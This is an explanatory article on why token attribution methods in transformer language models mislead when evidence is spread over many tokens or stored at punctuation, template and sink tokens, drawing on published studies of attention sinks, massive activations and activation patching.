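# Why token attribution fails when evidence is spread out or carried by formatting tokens

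## What token attribution measures and what it assumes

Token attribution is a way of explaining a particular output of a language model by scoring how much each input token, or group of tokens, contributed to it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) mentions using these scores to supply citations for generated statements, identify biases, and check whether a model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. Most of the ways the scores can mislead come from how a transformer, the network design behind today's main language models, moves information between positions in the text.

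### Tokens, layers and activations

A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a newline, or a special marker that never occurs in ordinary writing. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer, so a 24-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 768 activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

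A layer consists of attention, which carries information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector already at each position instead of overwriting it, which helps some trace of the original token survive many layers.

In models that generate text, the causal mask prevents each position from using information from later positions. A comma's activation can therefore reflect the clause before it but not the clause after it, and the activation at the first token of a prompt can reflect only that token.

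### One attention head

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. For position i, a head compares a query vector, computed from the activation at i, with a key vector from every position j up to and including i. The comparison yields a raw score sᵢⱼ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)]

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a value vector vⱼ from each activation, and its output at position i is the weighted sum of those vectors:

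αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through a three-token case in which the last position puts 30.9% of its weight on the first token, 44.0% on the second and 25.1% on itself. Position j contributes the product αᵢⱼvⱼ, its weight times its value vector, so these percentages are not shares of influence. A position with weight 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a position with weight 0.20 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.40, five times as long. The value vector is also computed from the activation at position j in that layer, which by the middle of the network can be quite different from token j as it appeared in the text.

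### A chat prompt, token by token

A conversation with a chat model is a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Software inserts markers that show who is speaking and where a turn begins or ends. The table shows a one-line restaurant review in the format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* page documents, with no system message and each word counted as one token.

| Position | Token | Kind |
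|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the beginning of the text | BOS token |
| 2–4 | marker opening a header, the role word "user", marker closing the header | chat-template tokens |
| 5 | blank line | chat-template token |
| 6–9 | The noodles were superb | words |
| 10 | comma | punctuation |
| 11–14 | and we sat outside | words |
| 15 | full stop | punctuation |
| 16–18 | Positive or negative | words |
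| 19 | question mark | punctuation |
| 20 | marker for the end of the turn | chat-template token |
| 21–23 | marker opening a header, the role word "assistant", marker closing the header | chat-template tokens |
| 24 | blank line | chat-template token |

BOS stands for beginning of sequence. Thirteen of the 24 positions hold formatting tokens, which mark structure more than they convey meaning. Other models use different markers (Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists another set), so the same review occupies different positions in different models.

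Positions 1 to 5 come before the review, so under the causal mask their activations are the same whether the review is glowing or furious, and they cannot hold evidence about the food. Positions 20 to 24 come after the whole review and can hold any of that evidence. The model computes the first token of its answer from the activation at position 24, which is a blank line. In a prompt like this one, any information the model uses from the review must therefore reach a formatting token, either directly from the review's words or through other formatting tokens.

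### Three families of methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a piece of the input as having influenced an output if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. The influence of a piece s is the drop from log p(Y | X) to log p(Y | X without s), where p(Y | X) is the probability of output Y given input X. Because the definition doesn't refer to the model's internals, it is useful for evaluating methods that use them.

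Removal methods measure this drop directly. They delete or mask a piece of text, run the model again and record the result. Doing this one piece at a time is called leave-one-out. Each output to be explained requires an extra run for every deletion.

Attention methods reuse the attention weights the model has already computed, averaging them over heads or chaining them through layers. They need very little extra compute, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) cautions that the resulting scores do not directly measure causal influence.

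Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if a token's embedding shifted very slightly, and a common version multiplies that sensitivity by the embedding. Relevance propagation, a closely related method, starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes its rules as keeping the total constant from layer to layer.

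### Does position i still stand for token i?

Many uses of these methods assume that the activation at position i still represents token i. Attention diagrams that draw lines between words depend on this assumption completely, while deleting text depends on it least, because the deletion happens before the model computes any activations.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, pointed out that researchers were making this assumption without justifying it, and tested it on BERT, an older 12-layer model that reads in both directions. They passed 408 examples (21,723 tokens) through the model and trained simple mappings to recover the original token from each activation. A linear mapping recovered 93% of tokens even at the last layer. They also used gradients to estimate how much of each activation came from its own token. The median share was 30.6% after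 the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributor to the activation at their own position.

So an activation can reliably identify its token and still consist mostly of information from other tokens. The exact percentages should not be applied to current chat models, because BERT, unlike them, has no causal mask, and the size of a gradient only approximates contribution. But the mixing comes from stacking attention layers, and current models stack more of them.

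Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early-layer head at the comma in the review puts 0.8 of its weight on "superb", and so writes a positive signal into the comma's activation. In a later layer, a head at position 24 puts 0.6 of its weight on the comma and 0.05 on "superb". The model answers "Positive". An attention map of the later layer gives the comma twelve times the weight of "superb", the only word of praise in the review, so a reader who takes the map at face value will conclude that the model relied on punctuation. Multiplying along the path gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from "superb" through the comma, and adding the direct 0.05 gives 0.53. This calculation ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, but it correctly identifies "superb" as the source of the positive signal.

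If we delete the comma and run the model again, the answer probably stays the same, because "superb" is still in the text and later positions can pick up the praise instead. Leave-one-out therefore gives the comma a score near zero. In activation patching, we restore the text and overwrite only the comma's activation, in the later layers, with the one from a run on "The noodles were dreadful". The answer may well flip. Both results are correct, because the comma contributes almost nothing as a piece of text, while the activation at the comma contributes a great deal.

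Some tokens act as storage tokens, meaning their activations hold earlier material for later use. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, call this pattern the summarization motif. They found that erasing the sentiment signal at commas alone cut a small open model's accuracy on film-review sentences from 100% to 82%. The pattern also occurs outside punctuation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which information about a person or thing with a multi-token name gathers at the name's last token.

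### Three problems to keep apart

Misleading scores have at least three separate causes, and a fix for one can make another worse.

Evidence may be spread over many tokens. If the diner had praised the noodles, the broth and the dumplings, no single adjective would be necessary for the answer, and each would score low when removed alone. The same happens when a document states one fact several times. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that for 19.5% of the questions it examined about long illustrated documents, a needed fact also appeared outside the location that the benchmark had marked as correct. Checks by two human reviewers suggest that this is an undercount. The paper also distinguishes between removing one passage, which tests whether that passage is necessary, and removing every copy, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows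 which copy the model used.

Other attribution methods also score worse when evidence is spread out. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scored methods on Llama-3.1-8B by how much the model's confidence fell when the top-ranked tokens were blanked out and how much remained when only those tokens were kept. On questions with a single answer-bearing span, averaged attention scored 72.4 and integrated gradients, a refinement of the plain gradient, scored 61.6. On film reviews, where sentiment sits in many words, they scored 11.5 and 11.1. The paper's own method fell from 74.8 to 30.2. Part of the drop is probably due more to the text than to the rankings. Blanking out random tokens left confidence at 84 on the film reviews, against 51 on the questions, so even a perfect ranking would have had less room to score well on the reviews.

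A token can also receive heavy attention while contributing little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax weights have to sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. In widely used models, according to the survey, the first token often takes the largest weight in 98% of heads. In the review, that is the token at position 1, which can't carry any information about the noodles.

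The evidence may instead pass through a formatting token, as the praise did at the comma. On an attention map this looks just like a sink, because a token with no meaning of its own gets a lot of weight. Su and colleagues list strong delimiters among the usual sinks, so a full stop could be either a sink or a store of evidence. Stripping all formatting tokens from the map therefore removes the stored evidence along with the sinks.

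### Questions about the input and questions about a layer

Much confusion comes from asking a method about the original text and getting an answer about some layer in the middle.

| Family | About the original input | About an intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Does the output change without this text? | With activation patching: does the output change when this activation does? |
| Attention weights | No direct answer | In what proportions did this head draw on each position? |
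| Gradients and relevance propagation | How much does the output respond to this token's embedding, or how much credit reaches it? | The same for this activation; also, which input tokens went into it? |

Deleting text shows whether it affected the output, but not how. Patching shows that a position carried information the output used, without identifying which words that information came from.

Attention weights come close to describing the input only in the first layer, where the activations are still bare embeddings. In later layers, they connect activations that already mix information from several tokens. Even for a single head, the output doesn't always correspond to a unique set of weights. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has appreciably more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output.

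Gradients are the most flexible, because the calculation can start and stop anywhere. It should credit "superb" if it runs from the answer back to the embeddings, and the comma if it stops at a late layer. It would be a mistake to print that late-layer score over the comma in the original text. The calculation can also run from the comma's activation back to the embeddings, which is how Brunner and colleagues obtained their percentages. *DePass* (2025) does a similar analysis in the forward direction, by splitting activations into components and following them through the layers.

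All of this tracing involves approximation, but some steps are more reliable than others. With the attention weights held fixed, the path through the value vectors is linear, as Jantsch and colleagues note, so a method can trace credit through it exactly. The path through queries and keys, which determines those weights, runs through softmax and needs an approximation. A word that mattered because it redirected attention is therefore harder to credit correctly than a word whose content a head copied.

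## Telling an idle attention sink from a token that carries information

An attention map cannot show whether a token is an idle sink or stores evidence, so telling them apart requires other measurements. It helps to understand first why a trained model would attend to a token that gives it almost no information.

### Why heads attend to nearly empty tokens

Many attention heads perform a narrow function and are idle most of the time. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two examples. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes, and Guo and colleagues found one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and dormant on encyclopedia text.

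A dormant head still has to produce weights that sum to one. If it spread them evenly, it would add a blend of all the earlier value vectors to the activation, which would mostly be noise. If it instead puts nearly all the weight on one token with a tiny value vector, the weighted sum is close to zero and the head leaves the activation almost unchanged. Researchers call this a no-op, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

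The idea goes back to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark where each passage ends, and in layers 6 to 10 more than half of all attention went to them. An even split would have given the two separators in a 128-token input about 1/64 of the total. Heads working at a separator gave more than 90% of their attention to the separators themselves. If separators stored a summary of the passage for other heads to read, as Clark and colleagues first considered, those heads should have attended widely over the text. A head that linked direct objects to their verbs mostly attended to the separator when the current word was not a noun. Gradients also suggest that attention to separators was idle, since from layer 5 onward a small change in it barely affected the model's predictions.

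*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length (or norm) of the vector that each attention weight multiplies. Over 992 Wikipedia passages, weight and length were negatively correlated at BERT's separators (a rank correlation of −0.69), so heavy attention tended to fall on short vectors. The correlation was weaker at commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent at other words (−0.06). Commas and full stops contributed little on average, but their correlation is weak enough that individual commas may still contribute a good deal.

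Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the same pattern at the start of the input in text-generating models and named it the attention sink. They were trying to save memory in long conversations by discarding the oldest tokens. When Llama-2-13B read a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens available, its perplexity was 5,158 (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four with newlines gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens at the start, but it made little difference which ones. Xiao and colleagues explain the location by noting that every later position can attend to the first tokens, so training can easily turn them into sinks.

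Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) then examined the vectors behind the pattern in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A massive activation is a single entry in a position's vector that is thousands of times larger than the typical entry. LLaMA2-7B had at most four among roughly 40,000 entries in a layer, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Setting those four to zero where they first appeared cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average over 100 other texts left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends heavily on these entries, but they barely change between texts, so they cannot hold the evidence. Sun and colleagues also found that the sink tokens added nearly the same vector at every position that attended to them, so they act like a built-in constant.

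### Do softmax models need sinks?

At least one kind of task requires a single-layer softmax attention model to form an attention sink. Ran-Milo considers sequences that begin with a BOS token and contain one trigger at a random position. The model must output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else. Any such model that does this with small enough error has to put almost all its weight on BOS at every non-trigger position.

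The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some non-trigger position the model put a noticeable share of its attention weight on ordinary content. The output there must still be zero, so the matrix that produces value vectors would have to shrink that content to almost nothing. But the model uses the same matrix at the trigger, where the content must reach the output, so the matrix cannot shrink it. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solves the task perfectly with no weight on BOS.

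The theorem covers attention-only models on an artificial task, and for models with several layers it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one non-trigger position. It explains why heads that must switch off would form sinks, but it doesn't imply that every sink in a large model is needed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that removing BOS can badly damage a model trained with it, even though many of the heads that specialise in attending to BOS look redundant.

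According to Barbero and colleagues, whose work *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) summarises, sinks also slow the rate at which activations become too alike. This can happen in a deep model with a long text because each attention layer mixes information between positions. Heads that stay nearly inactive reduce this mixing.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) investigate why the first token becomes the sink. The causal mask forces that token to attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while the outputs at later positions are weighted averages of several. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues imposed the same condition on the token at position 16. The share of heads giving that token more than 0.3 of their attention on average rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in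 Mistral-7B.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created a sink in Llama-2-7B with the same kind of masking. Moving a token's attention output further from the average also created one, but scaling the whole vector by the same factor did not. In their account, the unusual vector activates a few feed-forward neurons, which produce the massive activations that dominate the query–key comparison in the next layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow this feed-forward step down to one entry in the input to one network.

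Attention sinks form differently in different architectures. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that replacing the position vector for position 1 with the one for position 2 left only 3% of the sink's usual attention, while blanking out the first token's own embedding left 99.7%. But models without GPT-2's position vectors also form sinks, as do models without the other parts of the circuit identified in GPT-2. A detector built around one model's mechanism may therefore miss sinks in another.

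Some researchers think sinks carry information. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest dimension of the sink tokens' keys mostly removed the sink pattern and lowered scores on two benchmarks, and concludes that the keys carry functional information. That is probably right, but keys determine how much attention a token attracts, so damaging them can break a head's off switch even if the token holds no evidence about the input. *BOS Summary* (2026) makes a stronger claim, citing recent analysis suggesting that sinks in models that process images encode global information that shapes the output. Sinks in these models can fall on image patches in the middle of the input, where they could have gathered such information, which a BOS token at the very start could not do.

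### What the causal mask rules out

The tokens before the restaurant review cannot store its content because the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. In a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, the BOS token cannot store content from any other token, because every layer computes its activation from its own embedding alone. Its activation at a given layer is therefore the same for every prompt, apart from rounding.

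The amount of attention that BOS receives can still vary. The apostrophe head attends to BOS except where its trigger appears, so a drop in that weight indicates that the trigger is present. That information comes from the attending position, since BOS itself supplies only a fixed vector scaled by the attention weight.

The same argument applies to any fixed opening, including the header tokens before a user's message and a system prompt that never changes. A full stop inside the message or a template token after it can hold evidence, but it may not. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop of a text can be a sink with nearly constant massive activations, while the second full stop has none.

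Some models, including Qwen2-7B, do not add a BOS token, so position 1 may hold an ordinary word, and its activation can carry information only about that word. A BOS token can also appear mid-sequence. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to position 16, it remained a sink in 43% to 76% of heads across three models, but it could have picked up information from the 15 tokens before it.

The argument fails altogether for models that read in both directions, which is why Clark and colleagues had to test whether BERT's separators stored anything. It also fails for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites findings that sinks in these models move or vanish between passes and that masking the strongest ones does little harm.

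### Counting attention

For tokens that the mask cannot rule out, the usual first step is to look for extreme attention. Su and colleagues' survey gives a formula. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that position i puts on position j. In a text of L tokens, token j counts as a sink if

A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + A_Lⱼ > τ × μ

where μ is the average of such totals over all tokens and τ is a large threshold, for which Su and colleagues give 1,000 as an example.

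A threshold of τ = 1,000 works only on long texts. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so the totals received by all L tokens add up to L, and their average μ is exactly 1. No token can receive more than L, so none can qualify in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer, even if every position puts all its attention on one token. The causal mask also lowers the maximum for later tokens. A token with only 200 positions after it can receive at most 201, counting attention from its own position, so a template token near the end of a long conversation would never reach the threshold.

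Kiya and colleagues avoid the second problem by averaging only over positions that can attend to the token. They warn that a fixed cutoff on this average is easier to pass in a short text, where each token gets a larger share of attention by default. Either way, the result is only a list of candidates, because attention alone cannot show which of them contribute little.

### Multiplying weight by length

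Kobayashi and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. They measure that length after the head's output matrix, which can stretch or shrink a value vector before it joins the activation. Suppose a head at the end of the restaurant review divides its attention like this:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
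| BOS | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "superb" | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| All others | 0.05 | varies | varies |

BOS has eighteen times the weight of "superb" but contributes less than half as much.

The gap between attention and contribution can be just as large in real models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models that take both images and text. In the four with strong image sinks and ordinary full attention, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. When Zhang and colleagues edited the sinks' keys to stop them attracting this attention, most of it moved to the text's sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points.

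In the Gemma-4 models, by contrast, most layers attend only within a sliding window, which often leaves the text's sink out of reach, and a few image tokens take its place. These tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, and editing them in the same way noticeably changed the models' predictions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that value norm is an unreliable way to find sinks across model families. Their detector, which checks whether a token's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, found sinks in every affected model. For attribution on Gemma-4, however, value norm was more useful because it showed that the heavily attended tokens were contributing, whereas the key detector flags both idle and active sinks.

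Weight times length doesn't account for a vector's direction. If another token contributes a vector of length 0.20 pointing exactly opposite to the one from "superb", the two cancel and the head adds nothing from either. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use, or be the same for every prompt, like the constants Sun and colleagues found.

It also leaves out the attention that BOS takes from other tokens. If we remove BOS from the example and renormalize with softmax, the other tokens' total weight rises from 0.10 to 1. The weight on "superb" rises from 0.05 to 0.50, and its contribution from 0.20 to 2.00. BOS contributes only 0.09 itself, but it makes every other token's contribution ten times smaller. This would help explain why Xiao and colleagues found that discarding meaningless tokens ruined a model's predictions. It also means that leave-one-out can give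 BOS a very high score even though it holds no evidence.

### Replacing the value vector

To separate what a token supplies from the attention it receives, we can hold all the attention weights fixed, change only the suspect token's value vector, and see whether the output changes. Setting the vector to zero tests whether the token supplies anything. Replacing it with its average over many inputs, or with the vector from one other input, tests whether what the token supplies depends on the input.

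Sun and colleagues applied the same logic when they compared setting an activation to zero with setting it to its average, but they edited the activation itself, which feeds the keys as well as the values. The collapse they saw after zeroing it could therefore come from disrupted attention as much as from missing content.

The second review should differ from the first in the evidence under test, with "dreadful" in place of "superb". If both reviews praise the food, swapping the value at the comma will probably have no effect even if the comma stores the sentiment. Swapping the value at BOS changes nothing, because the two vectors are identical. A null result in one head doesn't show that a token is idle, because other heads or later layers may use information from the same position.

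### Two computations behind one pattern

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) combines these measurements to distinguish an adaptive no-op from a broadcast. In an adaptive no-op, a head turns off by attending to a nearly empty token. In a broadcast, many positions attend to one token and all receive roughly the same substantial vector.

A simple bound explains why a strong no-op sink must have a short value vector. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its weight, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The other tokens can then offset at most εV of what the sink supplies, so

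length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 4, an idle sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, so a sink with a value vector of length 3 could not be idle.

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, one for each computation. In the first, a head had to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and copy the rest. It learned to make the flagged tokens attend to a sink with a value vector near zero. In the second, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one chosen token to every position. The token it attended to had a value vector as long as any other (about 5.5), and the updates had a stable rank close to one, so nearly all of them were multiples of a single vector.

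Both patterns appeared in DINOv2-G, a large image model. Sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and updates of rank close to one. Fesser and colleagues then intervened on both kinds of sink in pretrained image models. The table shows their results, and its last column lists the results we would expect from the definition of a storage token.

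| Change made at the token | Idle sink | Broadcast sink | Storage token (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Use the sink's average value, or its value from another input | Little effect | Fairly small effect | Large effect if the inputs differ in the evidence |
| Block attention to it | Large effect | Large effect | Large effect |

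Blocking attention is the least informative of the three tests because it disrupts the model whatever the token does. The second row matters most for attribution. The broadcast sinks supplied something the model needed, but most of it was the same from image to image. So even a token with a long value vector and a large effect when zeroed may hold no evidence about the particular input, and only the swap can show whether it does.

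All of this evidence comes from toy tasks and image models with bidirectional attention. The tests don't depend on images, but we don't yet know how often each kind of sink occurs in language models.

### Sinks that appear partway through the model

A token can also change roles between layers. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 model families on long mathematical reasoning texts. They call tokens primary sinks if they become sinks at the same early layer as BOS and remain sinks. Secondary sinks appear mainly in the middle layers, take a smaller share of attention, and last 2 to 22 layers. They list six families that have secondary sinks, all from the Qwen line: Qwen2, Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen3 and QwQ. Their main worked example, DeepSeek-14B, also has them.

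In one text that DeepSeek-14B processed, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary up to layer 22. The feed-forward network in that layer then turned their vectors to almost exactly the direction of the BOS vector and made them far longer, while their keys and values became shorter than average. The change had been building for several layers, and by layer 19 the future sinks already clustered apart from similar tokens. Secondary sinks emerge around the depth where attention to BOS is weakest, which suggests that they compensate for that weak attention.

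Secondary sinks are usually tokens with little meaning of their own, and they can occur anywhere in the text. Because they come after other material, the causal mask does not stop them from holding evidence in earlier layers. Sun and colleagues suggested that models turn delimiters into sinks only after a few layers because attention first needs time to copy any useful content elsewhere. If the same is true of secondary sinks, a token could store evidence at layer 15 and be nearly empty at layer 25, and a test at one depth would give the wrong answer for the other. Wong and colleagues did not test whether these tokens hold evidence before they become sinks, and they leave open how secondary sinks affect the generated text.

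Chat-template tokens can also be sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, the two template tokens right after BOS and before the user's message were primary sinks. A template token after the message could receive just as much attention and still hold the evidence, so it should be tested with a value swap at each layer where heads attend to it.

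## Testing how much information punctuation and separators hold

A value swap shows whether one head reads input-specific content from a token. Researchers work with the token's full activation to find out how much information a comma or newline holds and whether the whole model relies on it. They decode the activation, patch it, remove it, or keep it and remove everything else.

### Four tests and what each one shows

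Suppose we suspect that a set of positions, such as the comma and full stop in the restaurant review, holds information the model needs at a certain layer. Those positions are necessary at that layer if the model fails when we erase only their activations. They are sufficient if the model still succeeds when we keep their activations and erase all the others.

| Test | What we do | What a positive result shows |
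|---|---|---|
| Decode | Train a separate model to reconstruct the earlier text from the activation | The information is present |
| Patch | Swap in the activation from a contrasting text | The difference between the two texts reaches the output through this position |
| Remove | Replace the activation with zeros or an average | The position is necessary |
| Keep only | Replace every other activation | The position is sufficient |

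A position can be sufficient but not necessary, or the reverse. If the comma and the full stop both hold the praise for the noodles, each may be sufficient but not necessary, because the model can use the other. A BOS token that serves as an attention sink can be necessary while holding no evidence. Of the four tests, patching with a well-chosen contrast comes closest to identifying a storage token.

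Results also depend on the layer tested. After the last layer, only the final position feeds the output, so that position is necessary and sufficient whatever token it holds. This makes it easy to read too much into late-layer results for a prompt's last token.

### Decoding: information is present almost everywhere

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much of a sentence its full stop holds. They took the full stop's activation at five depths in seven language models, including Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained small transformers to write out the preceding text from it. They counted an answer as correct only if every word matched. For simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, the transformers were right every time at every depth, including after the first layer. They were typically right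 more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% of the time for sentences with varied grammar.

The scores on varied sentences are better evidence that full stops hold a detailed record than the perfect score on simple sentences. The simple sentences drew on 80 nouns and 16 verbs, which allows about 100,000 combinations, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. The activations contained between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, which can hold far more than that.

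McCoy and colleagues point out that a newly trained decoder read the record, so these results do not show that the language model itself uses it. In a later experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, they replaced the activations at all input tokens with approximations and checked the model's own answers. That experiment tests what the model itself uses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the full stops.

Tokens other than punctuation also hold this kind of record. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructs text from a single token's activation, and its examples include fragments that end in ordinary words. It recovered "in the Centre-Val de Loire" exactly, and its only error in "is the second era of the Hade" was writing "third" instead of "second". A decoder that succeeds at a comma should therefore be compared with decoders at nearby words.

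Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, made that comparison. They combined a token's activations from all layers into one vector eᵢ, gave it to a trainable copy of the model, and scored how well the copy could reconstruct the text before the token:

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

A lower score means a better reconstruction. On fragments of Wikipedia, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, and nouns had among the highest. So minor tokens seem to hold more context than content words. But the score also reflects what the decoder can guess from its knowledge of English, and some kinds of token may follow more predictable text. The score also pools all the layers, so it can't show at which layer the information arrives or leaves.

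### Patching: the summarization motif

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that is present. In one of their artificial stories, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, both get an invitation, and the model has to complete "Jack feels very". They measured the gap between the model's scores for words like "excited" and words like "nervous". They then swapped in value vectors from a version of the story with the preferences reversed, freezing the attention weights so that the model could not respond by attending somewhere else.

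In Pythia-2.8B, changing only the words before the commas reduced the gap by 38%. Changing only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and changing everything reduced it by 75%. About half the effect of the stated preference therefore passed through punctuation. They repeated the experiment in six other models:

| Model | Words before the comma | Commas and full stops | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
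| Pythia-2.8B | −38% | −37% | −75% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −46% | −68% | −152% |
| Mistral-7B | −16% | −100% | −155% |
| Gemma-2B | −68% | −42% | −152% |
| Gemma-7B | −42% | −52% | −120% |
| Qwen-1.8B | −71% | −72% | −181% |
| Qwen-7B | −32% | −36% | −145% |

Punctuation matters in every row, though the balance between the two routes varies a lot. The effect splits evenly between them only in Pythia-2.8B. In the other six models, the joint effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because each route partly compensates for a change in the other. If so, patching the comma alone would understate its effect.

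When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each preference, the effect of the full stops also rose relative to that of the phrases. The ratio of the two effects was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. In a long prompt, the words that express the evidence may therefore have less direct effect than the punctuation after them. But 22 tokens is too short a distance to extrapolate this trend to a long document.

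In the film-review experiment, erasing the sentiment direction at the commas cut accuracy from 100% to 82%. Erasing it at every token cut accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, so erasing it at the commas alone caused nearly half of the full drop. Erasing random directions at every token changed accuracy by less than one point. Replacing each comma's whole activation with the average comma activation cut accuracy to 81%, almost the same as erasing sentiment alone, which suggests that sentiment was nearly all the commas contributed to this task. The average preserves any fixed contribution a comma makes as an attention sink, so this loss must come from content that differs between reviews.

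Some storage tokens were ordinary words. In GPT-2 small, the prompt gives an opinion of a film and ends with "This movie is". Two heads in layer 7 copied sentiment from the opinion words to that second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there. In Pythia-2.8B, the party story involved a longer chain, from the preference to the comma, then to the repeated name and the word "feels", and then to the final position. An attribution that stops one step back from the answer would credit the name, although the name itself has nothing to do with parties.

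### Removing and keeping only: three models disagree

Sentiment is simple to store, since one direction in the activation captures most of it. In *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, Chauhan and Geiger (2024) studied a GPT-2 small fine-tuned on RuleTaker, a dataset of short facts and rules with questions about what follows from them. They found that the model gathers crucial information about rules and sentences at the full stops.

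Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, which first circulated in 2025, asked whether this holds in other models. A typical prompt states that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, then asks whether Harry is round. The model answers true, false or unknown. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the task, since none did well without it, and reached 96% accuracy with GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B and 93% with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Then, one layer at a time, they set activations to zero, either at all full stops and question marks or everywhere else. With layers counted from zero, they found:

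| Model | Punctuation sufficient | Both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Layers 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 layers |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last layers | First layer only |
| Gemma-2 2B | Layers 12, 15 and 17 | None |

This suggests that the storage seen in GPT-2 is not a general property of language models, though the GPT-2 result itself needs closer examination.

When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately in GPT-2, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. In prompts like the one about Harry, the question mark is the final token. If the model answers from that position, we can learn almost nothing about punctuation from the question mark's importance in late layers. This may not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's punctuation should then have been necessary in the last layer, but it was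 only sufficient.

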